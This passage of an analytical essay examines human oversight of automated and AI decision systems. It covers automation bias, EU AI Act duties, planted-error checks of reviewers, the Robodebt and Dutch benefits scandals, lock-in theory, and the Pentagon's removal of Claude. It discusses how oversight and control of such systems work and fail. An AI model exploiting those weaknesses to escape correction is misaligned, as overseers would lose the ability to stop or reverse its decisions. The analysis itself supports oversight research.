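Neither study closely resembles management. The doctors still held the camera and examined every patient, while a manager who approves rotas may not write one for years, so she could lose more of her skill. But judging a finished rota is easier than writing one. The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors suggest a problem for new managers. These doctors found more polyps while the AI was helping, but after the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, almost none of the improvement remained once the AI was gone. Working with a good system had not taught them to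 do as well without it, which will also matter when an organisation wants to remove one.

### The legal duty to review

European law relies heavily on human reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. *Better together*, a legal analysis of the Act, notes that this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

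Recruitment software counts as high-risk, as does software that decides on promotion or dismissal. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company selling recruitment software often builds it on another company's language model and may not know enough about that model to explain it. The employer who buys the software knows even less, yet its reviewers are supposed to spot the model's mistakes.

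The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is stricter but covers only people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. Platforms must give their reviewers the training and authority to overrule the software, and may not punish them for doing so. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

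Article 14 requires that somebody be able to overrule the system, while the directive requires somebody to make the decision. But an area manager who clicks "approve" after fifteen seconds has formally made a decision, and it may be hard for a court to tell how much thought the manager gave it.

### Does the duty legitimise bad systems?

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Research on automation bias and on people's poor decisions about when to overrule algorithms supports this. Because the policies are written as if people could provide that oversight, governments can use them to justify adopting faulty or controversial algorithms. When something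 goes wrong, the blame falls on front-line clerks instead of the officials who bought the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, took a similar view in its policy brief on the draft AI Act. The brief recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or adds to the harm. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the hiring and lending experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

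Defenders of the duty can reasonably reply to the first objection that some reviewers do improve on the system, as the better judges did, and that abolishing review would remove their corrections as well as other reviewers' mistakes. Many of the failures come from bad conditions, such as having fifteen seconds per case, and the law can change those. The directive tries to do so by protecting reviewers who overrule the software. A worker facing dismissal also benefits from having a person to argue with, even if that person is often wrong.

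The second objection is harder to answer. A company can point to its reviewer as proof of fairness whether or not she ever catches an error. Meeting Green's demand for evidence would solve this, and a company could do so by keeping its reviewers and publishing how many of the system's errors they find.

### Remedies for weak review

A company can measure what share of the system's errors a reviewer catches by planting errors. It slips known bad decisions into the queue, counts how many the reviewer stops, and withdraws the rest before they take effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a version of this called "reliance drills". Anthropic's test with planted commands shows that the method can reveal a decline that approval rates would not show. The company needs a fair number of planted errors to learn much, though. If a manager stops 12 out of 20, her true rate could be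 anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to include some that the system would not flag, or the test will measure only errors of commission. The test also can't cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output should help them notice what the system left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted the influence of a first suggestion. But everyone in the West Point experiment gave an answer first, and some still switched to a wrong one. The Danish recruiters did best in the opposite order, looking at the AI's list and then searching for themselves, so doing independent work may matter more than when it is done. Deciding everything twice would cancel most of the savings, but a chain could ask managers to write one rota in twenty from scratch. That would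 keep them in practice and give head office something to compare with the system's version.

The evidence that protected time helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In Denmark, longer deliberation was associated with fairer lists, though recruiters may have deliberated longest over vacancies that were different to begin with. Extra time won't help the area manager if her screen contains nothing about the hospital, unless she uses it to ring the branch. Making it as easy to overrule the system as to approve may achieve more for less money, given how much a little extra effort put people off in the labelling experiment.

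Rewards for overruling the system need the most care. If the chain paid managers for every decision they overruled, they would overrule good ones. It would have to reward only justified overrulings and give credit for leaving good decisions alone. Paying people by results did not produce good judgement in the hiring and lending experiment, where participants could have earned more by following the AI but didn't. They received no feedback, and some complained about that in interviews. A manager can't learn which of her overrulings were right unless somebody follows up the cases, including those of the people she let the system dismiss.

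## From the first warning to the decision to stop

A reviewer who catches a bad decision corrects only that case. The system keeps making the same mistake until somebody with authority stops it, which can take years even after people inside the organisation know about the problem. Companies rarely publish enough to explain the delay, but governments sometimes have to, because courts and inquiries can demand their files.

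The four public systems below were much simpler than current AI. Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm used preset rules or statistical formulas. The Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to choose which benefit claims to check, but much of the damage came from a rigid rule that officials applied afterwards.

| System | Start | First internal warning | First outside warning | Suspension | Repair |
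|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Pilots in 2015, full launch in September 2016 | November 2014 | December 2016 | Pause in January 2017, end of averaging on 19 November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, compensation in 2022 and 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Strict repayment rule from 2009 | 2009 | By December 2013 | November 2019 | From December 2019, unfinished in February 2024 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Date unclear | By April 2015 | Summer 2015 | Settlement in 2022 |
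| English exam grades | Results on 13 August 2020 | Before results day | 15 June 2020 | 17 August 2020 | The same week |

In Australia, the Netherlands and England, somebody raised the eventual problem before the system had harmed anyone.

### Robodebt

Australia had compared benefit claims with tax records for years. When the two did not match, an officer looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. From September 2016, software sent 20,000 notices a week and told people to explain the difference online, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

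If someone didn't reply, the software spread their pay evenly over the period the employer had declared, often a whole year. It then charged them for any apparent overpayment, and could add a 10% penalty. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then has no income and honestly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

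In November 2014, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled the other department while the proposal was being prepared. It also found that a second official had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

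People found the errors quickly once the scheme was fully running. By December 2016 the press was widely reporting wrong debts, and the country's main welfare organisation had explained the averaging error in a letter to the minister. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, about four months after the launch.

The government paused the online system that January, but only to improve how it worked. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law, and it resumed. He had seen the 2014 advice, but officials had falsely told him that they had since changed the scheme to deal with it. They also gave him new in-house advice that cited no statute or case in support of averaging. Ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years, so an outside check that relied on false information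 lengthened the delay.

More warnings followed in July 2017. A senior tax official asked the Department of Human Services to explain how it was using tax data or stop using it. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that a barrister, Peter Hanks, told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and that a summary reached the head of the department. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this partly because the tribunal did not publish the decisions.

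In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz also concluded that averaging was not permissible. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, its advice stayed in draft, and the Department of Social Services did not pass it on to the department running the scheme. Two people then challenged their debts in the Federal Court, which led the government to consult its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who advised against averaging in September 2019. On 19 November, 34 months after the pause, the minister ended debts based solely on averaging.

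Much of the harm came during those 34 months. By 27 January 2017, the online system had charged 99,404 people using averaging. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The counts of people charged and people refunded don't cover exactly the same group, because some people never paid and others received debts through earlier, manual versions. But they suggest that most of the victims were charged after the warnings of early 2017.

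Compensation took longer still. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the payments made in 2022 at about A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The judgment, Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, so the average would be A$3,800 each. The Department of Social Services expected payments to start before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements*).

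### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents paid the rest of the cost. If a parent hadn't paid her full share, or had left out a signature, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €200 of her own share unpaid would owe €10,000. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest debts.

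In 2009 the tax office had asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, about this rule. He thought that the office needed to assess each case individually and could reclaim part of the money, but he called the strict version "arguable". The office chose the strict version, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, let it stand. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives of the States General, describes how officials then extended the rule to administrative errors.

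A second rule made the debts harder to pay. If the office suspected a parent of malice or gross negligence, it refused to adjust the repayments to the parent's income. The parent with the €10,000 debt then had to pay about €417 a month for two years. Between 2012 and 2019, the office labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people this way. A later check of random cases found that, by 2020 standards, the label was unjustified in 94% of them. A 2016 memo proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without verification, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. It is unclear whether officials acted on it.

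The learning model helped select claims, which people then checked by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used nationality in a discriminatory way. The tax office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider, so better software would not have prevented all the harm.

It is hard to say when the decision delay began. Parents began writing to the social affairs minister in December 2013. In late 2014, tax officials told Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, that the strict rule could cause serious financial problems, and suggested reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. The Ministry of Social Affairs did not want to change the law, and the proposal went no further. In March 2017, an internal memo recommended compensating several hundred families in a case known as CAF 11, but management rejected the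 idea. The National Ombudsman made the same recommendation that August, and ministers treated the case as a one-off.

Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, told the inquiry that he understood only on 4 June 2019 that the tax office had wrongly treated these parents as potential fraudsters. He learned of other cases that summer but let compulsory collection continue until parliament insisted on suspending it in early November. The government replaced the strict rule in December.

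The decision delay was about five years if counted from late 2014, when officials described the pattern, and five months if counted from when Snel understood it. Ministers complained to the inquiry of a "layer of loam" that kept information from reaching them. They have an obvious interest in saying that nobody told them, but the inquiry also found little sign of officials' concerns in the documents ministers were sent. It added that ministers did not ask probing questions about the signals they did receive.

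DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud. The government, which had already promised victims €30,000 each, resigned over the inquiry's findings in January 2021 (DutchNews.nl, 2021). By Christmas 2019 it had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in CAF 11, but many others were still waiting in 2024. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

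### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared claimants' answers with employers' records, sent questionnaires to people it flagged as suspicious, and could treat a missing reply as fraud. WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says* reports that the agency made tens of thousands of false fraud accusations in those years. State law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed sum.

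Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and that summer the agency stopped letting the software make fraud decisions on its own. Four months is a fairly short decision delay by the measure used here, although the agency had been using the system to accuse people for about a year and a half before the lawsuit. Repair was slow, and a $20 million settlement with victims came only in 2022.

The agency kept the rest of the system. In its reply to a state audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had slowed necessary changes. Its press release, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), still described replacing the system as a future project.

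### The 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools, England's education secretary told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange calculated grades. Teachers estimated what each student would have achieved, and a statistical model adjusted the estimates to keep national standards steady. A-level students, who mostly need their grades for university, got their results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' estimates, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

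On 15 August Ofqual tried to repair the process by publishing rules for appeals based on mock exams, but it soon withdrew them. On 17 August the government restored the teachers' grades. Its announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, also covered GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. Those results were due later that week, so the younger pupils never received the lowered grades.

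The decision to stop came four days after the results were released, but the warnings had begun much earlier. *The exams catastrophe* (2020), by the higher education think tank HEPI, traces the first to 15 June, when someone commenting on a research group's report predicted that about 37% of the younger pupils' grades might go down. In July, a parliamentary committee under Robert Halfon warned that the model could be unfair to some schools and asked Ofqual to publish it at once. In a letter of 6 August, Ofqual (2020) declined to publish the full method before results day, because students might learn their results early or wrongly think they had.

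The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm* reports that Halfon later accused the regulator of carrying on despite "serious doubts". Ofqual's chair told the committee in a statement that, with hindsight, the policy could probably never have succeeded, and pointed out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models. England was therefore no better than the others at acting on a forecast of harm, though it was much faster at responding once the harm had happened.

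### Why England reversed so quickly

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Separate letters, then press coverage within months | Single cases, scattered over years | Separate accusations | Everyone's results on one morning |
| Organisation of those harmed | Welfare groups early, class action in 2019 | Weak until the press and MPs took up the cause | Lawsuit in 2015 | Public protest within days |
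| Burden of proof | On the recipient | On the parent | On the claimant | Teachers' grades already on file |
| Old method | Available but slow | Partial repayment was possible | Staff could decide | Ready to use |
| Official gain | Expected savings | Savings target | Penalties | Steady national standards, no savings |

All four governments had another way to make the decisions, but England's was far cheaper. Ofqual already had a teacher's grade for every student. Australia had picked out 866,857 possible overpayments in its first three years of data alone. Staff would have needed 43 years to review them at the old rate of 20,000 a year, so going back to manual reviews meant giving up most of the expected savings.

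The burden of proof also mattered. Students in England had nothing to prove, but people who didn't reply to a Robodebt letter could be given a debt. In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. Some of the rest had moved house, and others didn't understand what to do. As a result, the people least able to complain were among the most likely to receive a debt. Those who did reply might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

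Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since several usually occur together. England's government also faced a deadline, because universities were filling their places that week. A benefit debt has no such deadline, so a minister can always ask for another review.

### What delays the decision

Savings already in the budget are the most obvious cause of delay. Australia's package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the money every year by cutting incorrect payments, and its benefits department worked under this arrangement until 2019. Michigan could collect penalties, but England had no savings at stake.

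The Australian government kept its scheme running even after it became clear that the scheme would never save as much as promised. By then, if the government had admitted the error, it would have owed refunds to everyone it had wrongly charged. The Dutch inquiry similarly found that ministers feared the cost of setting a precedent, although the cost of compensating the first few hundred families did not slow the decision. This kind of liability grows every month that a faulty system runs, so officials have more to lose by stopping the longer they wait.

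Ignored legal advice explains Robodebt well. The 2018 advice would be awkward only if finalised, so leaving it in draft was convenient. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that the Department of Social Services finalise all draft advice within three months or record why it won't. It also recommends attaching legal advice to new proposals and publishing significant tribunal decisions, which would have made the earlier warnings harder to conceal.

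The Dutch case shows almost the opposite problem. Officials consulted a lawyer, chose the harsher of two options and won in court. For years they treated those judgments as proof that they had no choice, and the Council of State changed its position only in October 2019. Legal approval can therefore prolong a harm as much as ignoring legal advice can. In England, MPs rather than lawyers gave the July warnings, but Ofqual did not have to resolve them before issuing results. In Michigan, a lawsuit preceded the decision to stop, which suggests that an outside court can shorten the delay.

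Blaming the people harmed may be the easiest cause to miss. In the three benefit systems, officials suspected the people affected of cheating, so a complaint could look like an excuse rather than evidence of a fault. The Dutch inquiry found that information for ministers often failed to separate fraud from innocent mistakes. Australian ministers attacked Robodebt's critics in the media and presented the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. English students could not be accused of cheating in their exams, because the exams never took place. Michigan is a partial exception, since it stopped soon after claimants sued, even though the software had labelled them fraudsters. The same suspicion could arise at work, where a manager may assume that an employee who complains about being dismissed by an AI system is just a poor worker.

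Split responsibility has weaker support as an explanation for delay. Michigan is the only case where responsibility was split between an agency and its vendor, and the agency said it needed the vendor to make changes. In Australia and the Netherlands, one part of government was responsible for policy and another for payments, and each could wait for the other to act. Responsibility was also split in England, where the education secretary had ordered the grades but Ofqual's chair said the regulator had the final say over the algorithm. The decision was still reversed in four days. Divided responsibility probably does the most damage when nothing else forces a decision. A company that buys an AI manager would face the same problem if the designer blames the settings and the company blames the model.

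### Current disputes

These causes depend more on budgets, law and attitudes than on the technology, so they are likely to apply to current AI as well. The delay would probably be longer with current AI, for two reasons. The flaw in averaging could be explained in one sentence, and stopping it still took five years, while a language model's faults can be much harder to explain. Averaging also treated everyone the same way, so a court could reject the method itself. If an AI system gives different reasons in similar cases, its victims may struggle to show that they have a common complaint. However, an AI system that can read payslips and employers' letters could avoid Robodebt's particular mistake, though it would not help people if their failure to reply still counted against them.

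One current dispute, again in Australia, concerns penalties for people on unemployment benefits. In October 2026, the government invited more than 50,000 people to claim compensation while reinstating part of the scheme, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the penalties and warned of unresolved legal concerns and weak safeguards. How far automation is to blame is less clear than with Robodebt, but the case shows that a suspended scheme may restart even when critics think the original problem remains.

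In the best-known American case, the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that projects how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care to people in its Medicare Advantage plans. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, they also allege that patients had to pay up to $70,000 themselves and that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the projections.

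InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected length. For a single 20-day stay, that would leave less than five hours' leeway, though the target may have applied to an average. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true, but if they are, staff had little real authority over decisions that were formally theirs.

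Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. A court did not order the company to hand over a wide range of documents until March 2026, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The families needed that order to find out how the company had used the tool, whereas anyone with a payslip could show what was wrong with averaging.

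By August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The families want compensation partly for premiums that they say were too high for the service patients received, and UnitedHealth wants to invoke a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The families' *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) says UnitedHealth raised this defence far too late, and shows that the court had not yet decided whether other patients could join the case as a group. A ruling could eventually bring refunds or change how insurers use such tools. But the lawsuit has gone on for nearly three years, which is too slow for a patient who needs three weeks of rehabilitation now. That patient needs someone at the insurer who can overrule the projection that day.

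## Why taking decisions back gets harder with time

Overruling one projection for one patient is the smallest correction an insurer can make. The insurer could also change the rules the tool follows, switch the tool off, or have its clinical staff take over all care projections again. These corrections vary in difficulty, and the larger ones become harder as an organisation comes to rely on the system.

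### Four acts of correction

To reverse a single decision, someone needs the authority to do it, a record of what happened, and the ability to give back what was taken. A supermarket can reinstate a wrongly dismissed shelf stacker with one phone call if nobody has taken his job. But the reversal leaves the system that made the decision unchanged, as happened when tribunals cancelled individual Robodebt debts.

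Changing the system's rules takes someone who understands why it goes wrong. In software with preset rules, the cause may be a single line. If an AI manager runs on a language model, usually only the designer can retrain the model. The chain can rewrite the AI manager's instructions, but it then has to test whether the new wording works and what else it changes.

Suspending the system requires an off switch and a way to operate without it. A chain can stop hiring for a month with little disruption, but a branch can't open without a rota. How long a suspension can last therefore depends on the fourth act, returning the work to people, who need the skill, time, records and authority to do it. England could return to teachers' grades quickly in 2020 because it already had them.

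An organisation can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. A chain with a good appeals desk might still be reversing individual dismissals years after its last experienced rota writer left. It would look responsive to anyone who complained, but it couldn't suspend its scheduling system for longer than a weekend. That would also weaken its position in a dispute with the system's designer over prices or a faulty update, because both sides would know that it couldn't stop using the system.

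Some harms are beyond all four. A worker dismissed in March who loses her flat in June can get her job and back pay in September, but by then somebody else lives in the flat. If a purchasing system wrongly drops a bakery that sold most of its bread to the chain, the bakery may have closed and sold its ovens before anyone reviews the decision. Compensation helps in both cases but doesn't restore what was lost. Being able to remove the system easily later makes little difference to harms like these. To prevent them, the chain has to correct the decision before the loss occurs, which for the flat meant within three months.

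### How dependence builds up

The people whose work the system took over are often the first to move to other jobs or leave. After a year the chain has moved its best rota writers to other jobs, and after three years many have left the company. Studies of doctors disagree about whether using AI for a few months weakens their skills, but managers hired after the change never learned to write rotas.

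The work also changes. People who write rotas by hand tend to use a few fixed shifts because they can remember them. Software can give each employee a different shift every day to match the sales forecast. A manager who took over again couldn't reproduce that, so the chain would also have to bring back fixed shifts, and staff who had arranged their lives around short shifts might object.

An AI system can make so many decisions that people can't take them back. The chain in the sampling example makes 10,000 decisions a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 104 people working eight hours a day. Australia faced the same obstacle with Robodebt.

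Records can disappear without anyone deleting them. A manager might once have written in a notebook that two employees shouldn't work together. If an AI system instead infers this from a pattern of shift swaps, the fact may exist only as a number in a file that no other program can read.

Contracts add exit fees, notice periods and disputes about who owns the data, and they can leave an organisation waiting for its vendor, as in Michigan. Some people will also defend the system because they gain from it, such as an operations director whose bonus depends on the wage bill, or employees who like swapping shifts on their phones. Other software may come to depend on the system's output. If payroll, deliveries and the sales forecast all read the rota automatically, switching off the scheduling system disrupts all of them.

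Some of this is easy to prevent. A chain can insist on readable records and a short notice period before it signs a contract. The loss of staff is much harder to avoid because the savings often come from cutting staff. A chain that kept everyone who could write a rota, with enough free time to do it, would save little by automating rotas.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

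One of his examples was lead in petrol. Lead let engines run at higher compression, so manufacturers designed high-compression engines and refineries supplied the fuel they needed. By the time governments took the health risks seriously, removing the lead meant changing the engines and refineries too.

When a chain has an AI manager in only one branch, taking decisions back is easy because the branch still has its old rota. But a few weeks in one shop reveal little about rare harms. Three years later, with AI managers in 400 branches, the chain has enough data to find a harm that affects one decision in a thousand, but far fewer people who could do the work instead.

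The dilemma describes a tendency. How badly it affects an organisation depends on how fast the harm becomes known and how fast dependence grows, and the organisation can influence both. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting harms. He recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, meaning that people can monitor them, change them quickly and tolerate the consequences if the choice proves wrong.

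Governments have also withdrawn technologies long after they became entrenched. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Requiring new cars to run on unleaded petrol, while older ones stayed on the road, spread the cost over many years. A company could do something similar by moving a few branches at a time back to human managers. But phasing out leaded petrol took decades and could not reverse the damage that lead had already done to children.

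### Arthur's model of lock-in

Collingridge's account concerns a single technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, studies what happens when two technologies compete. Increasing returns means each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter, for example because the product improves with use or because more people know how to use it.

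In one of Arthur's examples, all adopters have the same preferences. The table gives the payoff to the next adopter if everyone so far has chosen the same technology.

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter picks A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. The second does the same, since nobody has used B and it is still worth 4. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it. The mistake also becomes harder to correct. A subsidy of just over 6 would have been enough for the first adopter to choose B, but after 100 adoptions the next adopter would need more than 16.

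In management, A could be an AI manager that works alone and cuts costs from the first week, and B a system that helps human managers and improves as they learn to use it. Firms could then settle on A even if B would eventually have served them better. The model can't show whether B really is better, because that is an assumption about the payoffs.

Arthur's main version has two kinds of adopter. Suppose half of all firms prefer technology A by 2 points, half prefer technology B by 2 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, firms follow their own tastes. But once A leads by more than 20 adopters, its lead is worth more than 2 points, so firms that would otherwise choose B also choose A, and the lead keeps growing. If the two kinds of firm arrive in random order, one technology is certain to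 get that far ahead eventually, after about 440 firms on average, but which one does so depends on chance.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have questioned how often people get stuck with a worse technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they disputed the evidence for the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and argued that if switching is worth more than it costs, somebody can profit by organising it. This argument is good when the firm that chose the system bears the loss, but weaker when the loss falls on rejected job applicants, who have no practical way to pay an employer to use a better system.

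Common standards can also weaken lock-in. If firms can move their staff records, instructions and test cases from one system to another, some of what A's adopters build can be used with B. Suppose each adoption of A improved B by half as much as an adoption of B would. After 100 adoptions of A, A would be worth 20 to the next firm and B 19, so the gap would be 1 instead of 16. Standards mostly help a firm move from one AI system to another. They help less with returning decisions to people, though a manager who takes over will at least be able to read the records.

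### An illustration: a window of eighteen months

The figures in this example are invented. A chain's AI manager is doing harm that costs the chain $1 million a month, and the board compares costs over the next 24 months, so continuing costs $24 million. Returning the work to people would cost $6 million at the start. That cost rises by 8% a month as staff leave and other systems come to depend on the AI manager, so after *t* months it is

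6 × 1.08ᵗ million dollars.

| Month in which the chain discovers the harm | Cost of returning the work | Cost of continuing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.0 million | $24 million | Return |
| 12 | $15.1 million | $24 million | Return |
| 18 | $24.0 million | $24 million | About equal |
| 20 | $28.0 million | $24 million | Continue |

After about 18 months, taking the decisions back costs the chain more than living with the harm. If the chain discovers the harm in month 20, it saves $4 million by living with it. This can happen even if nobody is careless or dishonest. If the board reconsiders in month 24, taking the decisions back costs $38 million, and the case for continuing is even stronger.

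If returning the work takes six months and the harm continues throughout, the chain avoids only $18 million of harm, and the window shortens to about 14 months. A board that looked 48 months ahead would have about 27 months. Who bears the harm matters even more. If three quarters of the monthly $1 million fell on employees, continuing would cost the chain only $6 million over two years, so it would have no financial reason to return the work even on the first day.

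Suppose that 20 of the 400 branches keep writing their rotas by hand and train managers from the others. This fallback costs $100,000 a month and slows the rise in the cost of returning the work from 8% a month to 2%. In month 20, returning the work costs $8.9 million, which is $15.1 million less than continuing. The fallback has cost $2 million by then, so the chain is $13.1 million better off. Returning the work remains less expensive than continuing for nearly six years.

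The fallback is worth its $2 million if the chance of discovering such a harm in month 20 is above about 13%. It is worth less if the chain is likely to discover any harm in the first few months, because returning the work that early would be cheap even without it.

The weakest assumption is that the cost of taking decisions back keeps rising by 8% a month. A company that has lost everyone who knew the work can still recruit and train a new team, so the cost has a ceiling. If a new team and new procedures would cost $20 million, taking decisions back remains less expensive than continuing, however late the company discovers the problem. Lock-in in this sense happens only if the ceiling is higher than the cost of continuing, which is most likely where there are too many decisions for any team the company could afford.

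### Removing Claude from US defence work

In 2026, a contract dispute tested how quickly the US Department of Defense could remove an AI system it was already using. Anthropic's Claude was the only leading model available on the department's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month limit for removing its products.

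Estimates of how long it would take to replace Anthropic's AI tools ranged from three months to more than a year. The day before the ban, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) quoted people familiar with the dispute who expected a gap of at least three months, and possibly a year or longer. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, re-examine how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that a replacement worked as expected. The chief executive of one government contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

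The deadline moved twice. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, only on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July. By then, 98 of the 180 days counted from 2 April had passed, though some contractors had evidently heard earlier.

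Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a firm might depend on Claude without knowing it. Defense One reports that even before the ban, the department was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools.

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping one model for another was simple. Changing everything people had built around Claude took longer. Palantir's Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool, so the company had to rebuild parts of Maven. Users had also learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's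 mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Some staff resisted removing Claude, and Air Force Times quotes a technologist who said colleagues were delaying because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. This was reasonable, since a quick removal would have been wasted work if the ban ended. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran. In mid-March the department's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

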